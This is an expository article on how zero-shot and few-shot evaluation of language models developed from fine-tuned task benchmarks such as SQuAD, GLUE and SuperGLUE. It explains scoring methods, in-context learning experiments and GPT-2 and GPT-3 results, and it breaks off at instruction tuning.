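# How zero-shot and few-shot evaluation moved attention from task benchmarks to the overall capability of language models

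## How language systems were tested when each task had its own training set

Zero-shot and few-shot evaluation are two ways of testing a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. In zero-shot evaluation, the tester gives the model an instruction or a question with no solved examples. In few-shot evaluation, the tester also puts a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

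Before about 2020, researchers mostly built a system for one task, trained it on examples of that task and then measured how well it did. Once large models could attempt many tasks from a prompt, evaluators could test one unchanged model on all of them, and they began to ask how capable it was in general. They kept many of the earlier test items and metrics, along with some assumptions about what a score is useful for.

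By late 2018 the strongest systems were trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, fits the model's weights to a great deal of ordinary text. Nobody has to label this text, because the training procedure hides words, has the model predict them, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. The second, fine-tuning, continues training on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. Pretraining takes a lot of computation but happens only once, while fine-tuning takes little. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *BERT* that each of their results could be replicated from their pretrained model in an hour or less on a single Google cloud processor.

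### What a benchmark score licenses

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, or metric, that researchers use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds the condition that a research community must adopt the data and metric as its shared way of comparing methods. In the years before 2020, a language benchmark usually came with a training set too. Its makers split a collection of labelled examples into three parts. They released a large training set and a smaller development set, on which system builders could check their progress, and often withheld the labels of the test set.

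Researchers call this arrangement the common task framework. It needs a public training set, competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores their rules on data they have not seen. It dates from the 1980s and was a response to an older charge that language researchers had let themselves be "deceived by the glamour of (a would-be) theory". It spread through machine translation and speech recognition with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and data from IBM.

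The statistics behind it are simple. Suppose that every example, an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, is an independent draw from one distribution *D*. A system *f* earns *s*(*f*(*x*), *y*) on an example, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its score on a test set of *m* items is the mean

score(*f*) = (1/*m*) Σ *s*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

and this mean estimates how *f* would do on average over all of *D*. If the true accuracy is *p*, the estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For a system that is right 90% of the time, that is 0.3 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 items and nearly 2.5 points on one of 150.

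If two teams train on the same data and one scores clearly higher on the hidden test set, that team has the better method for learning the task from that data. Its method may not be better on examples from another distribution, even when the task has the same name.

### From labelled data to the leaderboard

To build the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. In one pair, the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity", taken from a passage explaining that precipitation is a product of condensation that falls under gravity. The researchers divided the articles at random, using 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

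They used two metrics, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a system answers "under gravity", half of the system's words are correct (a precision of 1/2) and it has found all of the reference answer (a recall of 1). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so this answer scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match.

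BERT, Google's pretrained model, had learned from 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. To turn it into a SQuAD system, Devlin and colleagues joined the question and the passage into one sequence. For each token *i* (a word or a piece of a word) the network computes a vector *Tᵢ*. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token *i* is

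P(start = *i*) = exp(*S*·*Tᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*S*·*Tⱼ*),

with a matching formula for the end. Three passes through the training set push up the probability of the correct start and end tokens, and they adjust all of BERT's weights along with *S* and *E*. At test time the system picks the stretch from *i* to *j* with the highest *S*·*Tᵢ* + *E*·*Tⱼ*, where *j* does not come before *i*.

The best version, an ensemble of seven such systems, scored 87.4 on exact match and 93.2 on F1, compared with 82.3 and 91.2 for humans on the leaderboard. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rajpurkar and colleagues had found that most human errors on SQuAD were disagreements about where an answer begins and ends, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A system with tens of thousands of training examples can learn where the annotators tend to begin and end their answers.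 The finished system also can only select a span of text from a passage. To classify film reviews, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the pretrained weights with a different output layer.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) used new test sets to check whether models' SQuAD scores would hold on other data. It found no sign that years of competition on one test set had inflated the scores. But every model lost F1 on new datasets, by amounts that depended heavily on where the text came from, while people's scores fell much less. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a related pattern in image classification, where the ranking of models stays largely the same from one dataset to another even though their accuracies change. A claim that one model is better than another therefore has more support outside its own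 benchmark than a claim that a model is 93% accurate.

Pretraining had weakened one premise of the framework, that everyone trains on the same data. SQuAD's leaderboard allowed any public data, and the BERT ensemble was fine-tuned on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, before SQuAD, though this changed its F1 score by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. BERT's pretraining data also included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) named this practice the "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" paradigm and criticised it for favouring models that train easily on unlimited data and pick up any statistical pattern in the fine-tuning set, whether or not the pattern has much to do with language. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find models that learn as people do, but it matters less to an engineer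 whose future inputs resemble the training set.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A single task was also a narrow test of models that could be adapted to many. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment). All nine drew on existing datasets, and their training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples. Competitors ran their systems on the test inputs and uploaded the answers to a website for scoring.

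The overall GLUE score is the unweighted mean of nine task scores. Where a task has two metrics, such as accuracy and F1, its score is their average. WNLI, a pronoun task with 146 test items, therefore counts as much as a paraphrase task with 391,000. On WNLI, none of the baseline systems in the GLUE paper beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more frequent answer. The best baseline had an overall score of 70.0, and BERT later scored 80.5.

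Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, tested people on the same tasks to find out how much room models had left to improve. They hired crowdworkers without special expertise, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. The workers' average GLUE score was 87.1. BERT beat them by more than 12 points of F1 on the Quora paraphrase task, but it had trained on 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE score dropped from 80.5 to 68.5. The workers had seen only 20 per task, so comparing the headline scores leaves out how much practice each side needed.

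*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best system had reached 88.4 on GLUE by early July 2019, little more than a year after the benchmark appeared. GLUE was close to saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Systems still had plain weaknesses, which showed on GLUE's diagnostic set of entailment pairs, written by experts to test things like negation and quantifiers. On that set, systems had reached only 0.42 on a correlation measure where people averaged 0.80.

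SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Its makers received about 30 proposals through a public call and chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and existing systems could not. Two were the hardest tasks from GLUE, one of them in a new form. Three of the eight had fewer than 1,000 training examples. As in GLUE, the overall score was the average of the task scores. To stop competitors from tuning their systems to the hidden labels, the rules limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month. People scored 89.8, BERT 69.0, and a version of BERT with extra training on related datasets 71.5.

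That gap of nearly 20 points closed in about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion weights scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and that an ensemble version led the ranking with 90.3 on 6 January 2021. Google's T5 + Meena had also passed the human baseline by then, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

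*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a model with a higher average score than people did not necessarily beat them on every task. The single model in *DeBERTa*, for example, trailed people on five of the eight tasks and led on three. Its largest lead by far was 9 points on MultiRC, a reading task. Without MultiRC, people would have led by an average of 1.2 points on the other seven tasks. The human score for MultiRC is also among the least comparable, since it came from MultiRC's creators and covered only part of the test set that SuperGLUE used.

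Other human scores were also rough, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that some rest on random samples of 100 test items per task. People scored 100% on COPA, a task about causes and effects, but a perfect score on 100 items is compatible with a true rate of about 97%, which is roughly what DeBERTa scored. A lead of 0.1 points over such a baseline is very weak evidence of whether people or models understand English better, but it does show that SuperGLUE had almost no room left to measure further progress against people.

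### One score, many fine-tuned copies

GLUE and SuperGLUE were both meant to measure general-purpose language understanding, and both gave each entry one overall score. That score often combined the results of separate models. For the SuperGLUE baseline, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task, and the rules did not require the copies to share anything. Some entries shared more, such as the best baseline in the GLUE paper, which was one network trained on all nine tasks together with a separate classifier for each. In either case, the average measured how well a pretrained model and a way of fine-tuning it worked when applied to each new set of labelled data.

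*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), released two months after the GLUE paper, introduced decaNLP, an early attempt to test one model on many tasks. It rewrote ten tasks, including translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, as questions about a text. For example, a translation item consists of an English sentence, the question "What is the translation from English to German?" and the German sentence as the answer. The paper's network had no task-specific components, so only the wording of the question could indicate which task to perform. The overall score is the sum of ten metrics, each ranging from 0 to 100.

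The best jointly trained version scored 571.7 out of 1,000 on the development data, slightly below the combined 586.1 for ten copies of the same network trained separately, one per task. Joint training affected the tasks unevenly. The translation score fell from 25.5 to 13.7, while the score on a task about types of relations between entities that were absent from the training data rose from 15.6 to 34.7.

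In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues called decaNLP more ambitious than GLUE but less immediately practical. Leaderboard results supported this view for the next two years, as fine-tuned systems improved their scores on GLUE and then SuperGLUE. The decaNLP network still needed training sets for its ten tasks, some with hundreds of thousands of examples. But McCann and colleagues found that, once trained, it could also do some text classification zero-shot, from a question alone.

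## How a model is scored from a prompt alone

GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, worked without the labelled training sets that the decaNLP network needed. Its developers trained it only to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web, and gave it every task as text to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how they scored these continuations, and evaluators still use much of the procedure.

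### From a test item to a prompt

The tester first chooses a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout used for every test item. A template for classifying film reviews might put "Review:" before the review and end with "Sentiment:" on the next line. A model trained on ordinary text is likely to continue with a word such as "positive" or "negative".

The tester then draws *K* examples, writes each one into the same template with its answer filled in, and puts them before the test item. Brown and colleagues drew new examples at random for every test item, usually from the benchmark's own training set. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. When *K* = 0, the test is zero-shot, and the model gets an instruction in plain language instead of examples. Brown and colleagues reported one-shot results separately because people often explain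 a task to each other with a description and one example.

More examples usually helped GPT-3, but not always, so where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried several values of *K* on the development set and used the best one on the test set. A few-shot score obtained this way depends on the development labels as well as those in the prompt. However, the development labels are used only to choose *K*, whereas fine-tuning uses labels to adjust all of a model's weights.

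### Comparing the likelihood of listed answers

On a multiple-choice item the model does not have to write anything. Given any text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If *c* is the prompt and *y* is an answer option made of the tokens *y₁* … *yₙ*, the total log-probability of the option is

log P(*y* | *c*) = Σⱼ log P(*yⱼ* | *c*, *y₁* … *yⱼ₋₁*).

The tester computes this for each option and takes the option with the highest value as the model's answer. Classification works the same way once the labels are words. For tasks with two labels, Brown and colleagues used names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

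The total tends to favour short options, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. One correction is to divide by the number of tokens:

per-token score = log P(*y* | *c*) / *n*.

Another is to compare the option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral text:

ratio = P(*y* | *c*) / P(*y* | "Answer:").

The ratio removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question. Brown and colleagues used the per-token score for most tasks. The ratio gave better results on the development sets of ARC and OpenBookQA, which contain school science questions, and RACE, a reading test, so they used it for those tasks.

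These rules can give different answers. In an invented question, option A has two tokens, with a log-probability of −4.0 after the question and −6.0 after "Answer:" alone. Option B has four tokens, and its log-probabilities in the same two contexts are −4.8 and −5.5.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −4.0 | −4.8 | A |
| Log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.2 | B |
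| Logarithm of the ratio | +2.0 | +0.7 | A |

With natural logarithms, A is about 2.2 times as probable as B after the question, so A wins on total probability. B has twice as many tokens, and its average log-probability per token is higher. The question makes A about 7.4 times as probable as it was after "Answer:", and B only about twice as probable, so the ratio favours A. If A is correct, the model gets this item wrong under the per-token rule but right under the other two.

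The per-token score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains, two models that give every piece of text the same probability can get different per-token scores if they split it differently. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, therefore divides by length in bytes instead of tokens and reports the result alongside the uncorrected score.

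*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. Oostermeijer's alternative computes the probability of each option under an explicit assumption about typical answer length, and it showed less length bias across benchmarks. Researchers still mix the older rules within one evaluation. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) used the plain total on a grammar test, divided by length in characters on five other benchmarks, and used the ratio on three.

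Testers can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt with letters and comparing only the letters' probabilities. The model then has to match each letter to its option, which it does not have to do when testers score the words of the options themselves. This format suits exam-style tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The scoring code still affects the results, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that different implementations of MMLU changed the ranking of models.

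### Letting the model write its answer

Translation, summarization and most mathematics problems have no list of options, so the tester has the model generate an answer. A program picks a next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step (they kept four) and returns the one with the best length-adjusted probability at the end. They scored the result with each benchmark's existing metric, such as exact match, F1 or, for translation, BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

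These metrics are less reliable when a model writes its own answer than when it selects a span of text, as BERT did. If a model answers SQuAD's question about precipitation with "It falls because of gravity", it is right, but it scores 0 on exact match and only 0.33 on F1. Testers therefore often tell the model where and how to write its final answer, and a program extracts it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model trained to reason, gives two examples of automatic checks. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek used these checks to reward the model during training, but they also work for scoring a test.

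If the scoring program cannot find an answer in the model's output, it usually marks the item wrong, so the score partly measures whether the model follows the format. When leading models answered at length in image-labelling experiments, *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) switched to a stricter prompt that asked for a single word.

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that gives different answers to the same prompt, which happens when the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, averaged 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. That average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. When the researchers instead took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%.

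### What the solved examples contribute

If examples teach a model a new task, a few-shot score partly measures how well the model learns. If they only show which familiar task to do, the score measures what the model learned in pretraining. Despite its title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al.) leaves this question open and intends its terms to cover both possibilities.

Some examples do help identify the task. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow. When the prompt included examples that each ended in a blank followed by the missing word, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%.

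Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that this is the main function of examples. They reasoned that a few translated sentences cannot teach a model French, so it must already have the vocabulary and grammar in its weights. They tested French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models. On the larger of the two, a template with just the language names and colons scored 33.3 BLEU with no examples, 27.6 with one, and 33.4 with ten. The score fell with one example because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. OpenAI had reported 22.4 for its own zero-shot prompt on what was probably the same model.

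These results show that a poor zero-shot prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. They are weaker evidence that a model never learns from the examples in its prompt, because they cover only one translation task, and OpenAI's score of 38.3 with 64 examples was higher than any score that Reynolds and McDonell obtained.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested more broadly whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt. They used six language models and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, and the researchers replaced the correct answers with random ones from the task's own options, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Scores mostly fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and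 1.7 in multiple choice. They should have fallen much further if the models were learning the task from how the examples paired reviews with labels.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly from inputs. Examples that contained only inputs, or only labels, were little better than no examples and sometimes worse. So the models used the examples to pick up the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout. Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

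But a model that can already tell a good review from a bad one has little need for correct labels in its examples. Testing whether a model can learn from examples requires a task where its existing knowledge is unhelpful or misleading. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes an experiment on six two-label tasks. The researchers reversed every label in the examples but kept the correct labels for scoring, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

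Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. When labels are random, a model can recognise the task but cannot learn it from the input-label pairs. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models and stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples. When labels are arbitrary numbers and the prompt doesn't describe the task, a model has to learn which number goes with which class. Accuracy then rose with model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 examples to do as well with arbitrary numbers as with the real labels. Models learned textual entailment more slowly than sentiment.

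The models might still have met similar tasks in pretraining. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ruled out exposure to the data by using private messages between two of the researchers. Given labelled examples, LLaMA-2 models guessed the sender of a new message significantly better than chance. The researchers also repeated the random-label experiment, measuring the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. On tasks where the models did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered this probability, sometimes with little change in accuracy. When labels contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, though, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new rule.

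These experiments settle the original dispute by showing that examples can do both jobs, and that how much they teach depends on the model and the task. Model size only roughly predicts how much. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two models given spoken recordings with shuffled labels used the examples mostly to establish the possible answers and the format. In the image experiments in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model, learned an arbitrary set of labels from the prompt, but on a task with ordinary labels its accuracy fell from 0.88 with no examples to 0.12 with four.

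A chance selection of examples can also sharply lower a model's score. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples with the same label. On test items with the other label, accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were balanced. If a tester draws examples at random from a task with two equally common labels, all eight labels will match about once in 128 draws, and all four labels in a four-shot prompt will match about once in eight. Liu tested only pretrained models of up to 8 billion weights in this comparison, but the result is a good reason to balance the labels.

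A model that learns to give correct answers may still not have found the rule behind them. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) made up 48 rules for which items belong to a category, such as requiring certain attributes to be low or high. They showed four models 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to identify each rule uniquely. The models often classified new items accurately, but when asked to state the rule, they tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many values. This matters if a tester wants to say that a model with high few-shot accuracy has understood the task.

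### Reasoning before the answer

Comparing the likelihood of answer options requires the answer to come immediately after the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The tester can ask for these steps with solved examples that show the working, or with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step".

Writing out the steps helps because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has written itself. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then only has to add two numbers. Formally, it first writes some reasoning *r* and then draws its answer *a* from P(*a* | *c*, *r*) instead of P(*a* | *c*). The tester usually scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit and correct working that ends in a wrong answer gets none. Scores with and without reasoning therefore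 measure the model under different conditions.

Solved examples that leave out the working can lower a model's scores on reasoning tasks. For *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, researchers compared prompts with no examples to prompts with three. The examples helped most models on question answering and summarization but lowered scores on mathematical and scientific reasoning. The researchers suspect that the examples, which showed only final answers, led the models to skip their reasoning. They did not test this by adding the working to the same examples.

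Even worked examples may add little for recent models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that, on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, a zero-shot instruction to reason was generally as effective as examples or more so. Better-written examples narrowed the gap and occasionally reversed it, as when Qwen2.5-72B received six of them on MATH.

### Prompting instruction-trained and reasoning models

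After pretraining, developers trained most of the models that people used in 2025 and 2026 on many tasks phrased as instructions, and often also rewarded them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Such a model usually responds to a plain request in a suitable format, and a reasoning model works through a problem without being told to. This removes two of the main reasons for putting examples in the prompt. Testers now mostly use zero-shot prompts that state the problem and the required form of the answer.

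DeepSeek went further and warned against giving R1 examples. Its paper states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends a zero-shot prompt, but the main text gives no figures to support this. The paper still reports a three-shot score for R1 on DROP, a reading test.

Other experiments partly support the warning. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems that change the rules of familiar situations. A later version of R1 got everything right without examples and scored between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the rules. Several models not built for reasoning also did worse with examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 0.89 to 0.67 on one set of rules.

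Smaller models in the R1 family behaved differently in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025). On AIME 2024, the versions with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion weights did best with exactly one worked example, and further examples rarely helped and often hurt. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds over 3 points, and small differences between prompts could be chance. Still, the result makes "consistently" too strong a word for the whole R1 family. A tester who wants a model's best score has to try prompts with and without examples on separate development items, as Brown and colleagues did when they chose *K*.

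Few-shot prompts and likelihood scoring remain useful for models that have had only pretraining. These models may not follow instructions reliably, but a tester can still compute the probability they assign to each option. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, so testers have to score the model's written answer instead.

Testers also increasingly run models as agents. The prompt describes a goal and some tools, such as a search engine or a command line. When the model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost. If the prompt contains no solved examples, the test is still zero-shot in that sense. The scorer often checks what the agent has done instead of what it has written. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, a repair counts if the corrected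 program passes its tests. DeepSeek reported a score of 49.2% for R1 on this benchmark. An agent's score also depends on the tools, the limits and the program that connects them to the model, so two testers can use the same model and instructions and still be testing different systems.

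## When prompted models caught up with fine-tuned systems

Evaluators kept many of the old test sets and metrics, so they could compare prompted models with systems fine-tuned for the same task. Between 2019 and 2023, prompted models went from trailing far behind fine-tuned systems to matching or beating them on some tasks, though fine-tuned systems kept a clear lead on others. The size of the gap also depends on which fine-tuned system is used for comparison, because a prompted model that beats a fine-tuned BERT may still score far below the best fine-tuned system on the same test.

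### GPT-2 and the first zero-shot scores

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Its training text came from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and rated favourably. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that ordinary text contains demonstrations of many tasks. When a page quotes a French sentence and then gives its meaning in English, a model that learns to predict the English words is also being trained to translate. A fine-tuned system learns the probability of an output given an input, but a language model can also take the task into account, because the description of the task is text too.

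Radford and colleagues tested this idea on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage in which some questions, such as "Why?", depend on earlier ones. The prompt consisted of the passage, the conversation so far and "A:". GPT-2 scored 55 F1, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. A fine-tuned BERT system was already close to the human score of 89. They found that GPT-2 often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage, so its score may overstate how well it could read.

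GPT-2 did worse on other tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it gave the exact answer 4.1% of the time, compared with 30% to 50% for systems that searched for a relevant text and extracted the answer from it. The prompt included example questions with answers, so this would now count as a few-shot score. To get summaries of news articles, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after each article and let GPT-2 continue. Its average score on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference, was 21.4. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the best specialised system scored 32.8. OpenAI called GPT-2's scores on such tasks "far from state-of-the-art" in its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

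GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. Most of these datasets are scored by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On the Penn Treebank, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 46.5 to 35.8. But GPT-2 had been trained to predict text, so these records show that it could handle unfamiliar text but are weaker evidence that it could handle unfamiliar tasks. It did much worse than the record on the eighth dataset, whose makers had shuffled the sentences.

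Radford and colleagues had trained models of four sizes, and the larger ones scored higher on most tasks. This was the main reason to expect an even larger model to do better.

### GPT-3's wins and losses

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues compared it with the best fine-tuned systems they could find on each benchmark. It came closest to them, and sometimes passed them, on questions of fact:

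| System | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned after extra question-answering pretraining | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

Like GPT-3, Google's T5-11B could answer only from information stored in its weights, while RAG could look up passages in an index of 21 million documents. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 with no examples in its prompt, and with examples it also beat RAG. Even with examples, it trailed the best systems by 4 points on WebQuestions and nearly 15 on Natural Questions.

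Brown and colleagues suggested that examples helped so much on these two datasets because the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3. They also noted that Natural Questions requires knowledge of fine details in Wikipedia, which may exceed what GPT-3 could store. Both explanations fit the results, but the researchers did not test them separately.

GPT-3's best-known record was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Its few-shot accuracy was 86.4%, compared with the earlier best of 68.0%. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because LAMBADA had no labelled training set for a specialised model to learn from, and the earlier record belonged to Turing-NLG, another large language model. PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, is a better test. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on it, against 79.4% for a fine-tuned model, but the researchers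 flagged the result because some test items may have been in GPT-3's training data.

GPT-3 also beat the best supervised translation scores that Brown and colleagues could find from French into English (39.2 against 35.0 BLEU) and from German into English (40.6 against 40.2). They doubted that these supervised scores were the true state of the art and warned that they did not know the translation literature well. GPT-3 was far behind when translating out of English, scoring 21.0 against 38.5 into Romanian, for example.

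On many other tasks fine-tuned systems won easily. GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, and the best fine-tuned system scored 85.6%. The gap was 27 points on the harder of two sets of school science questions (ARC) and 22 on OpenBookQA. It was wider still in reading comprehension:

- On RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese students, GPT-3 scored 46.8% on the high-school part against 90.0%.
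- On QuAC, where a student questions a teacher about a text, it scored 44.3 F1 against 74.4, and was 13 points below an early baseline from before BERT.
- On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, it scored 36.5 F1 against 89.1.

The exception was CoQA, on which GPT-3 scored 81.5 F1 with no examples and 85.0 with several, compared with 90.7 for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-2 had scored 55 a year earlier. A single score for reading comprehension would not have shown this difference between datasets. Brown and colleagues linked it to the datasets' answer formats. CoQA accepts free-form answers, which suit a model that continues text, whereas QuAC requires a span of the teacher's text.

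### SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task and submitted its answers to the official test server. The table shows one metric per task, but the overall average uses all of the benchmark's metrics.

| Task | What it tests | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
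| CB | Entailment | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | Causes and effects | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| RTE | Entailment | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (F1) | Reading | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | Reading with common sense | 91.1 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| **Average** | | **71.8** | **69.0** | **89.0** |

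GPT-3 beat BERT-large on four of the eight tasks and on average score, but it did not beat the best fine-tuned system on any of them. GPT-3 had 256 labelled examples across the benchmark, while BERT-large had trained on about 125,000. The version of BERT with extra training, which scored 71.5, had used about 630,000.

GPT-3 did worst on WiC, where it scored no better than guessing even after Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings. It also did comparatively badly on the two entailment tasks, RTE and CB, and on ANLI, a separate entailment test designed to fool models. Only the largest GPT-3 model did clearly better than chance on ANLI's third and last round, closing almost half of the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned score. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was specifically weak at comparing two pieces of text.

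The models in these comparisons differed in size as well as method, since GPT-3 had about 500 times as many weights as BERT-large and 16 times as many as T5-11B. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so we can't tell from its results how much fine-tuning would have improved it. Still, the results show that a large enough model, given a few dozen examples, could replace a typical fine-tuned system from 2018 on about half of the SuperGLUE tasks.

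### Instruction tuning changed what "zero-shot" meant

GPT-3 usually did better with examples than without them, possibly because its training text rarely looked like a test question preceded by an instruction. In 2021 two groups tried to fix this by fine-tuning models on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction. They then tested the models on other tasks.

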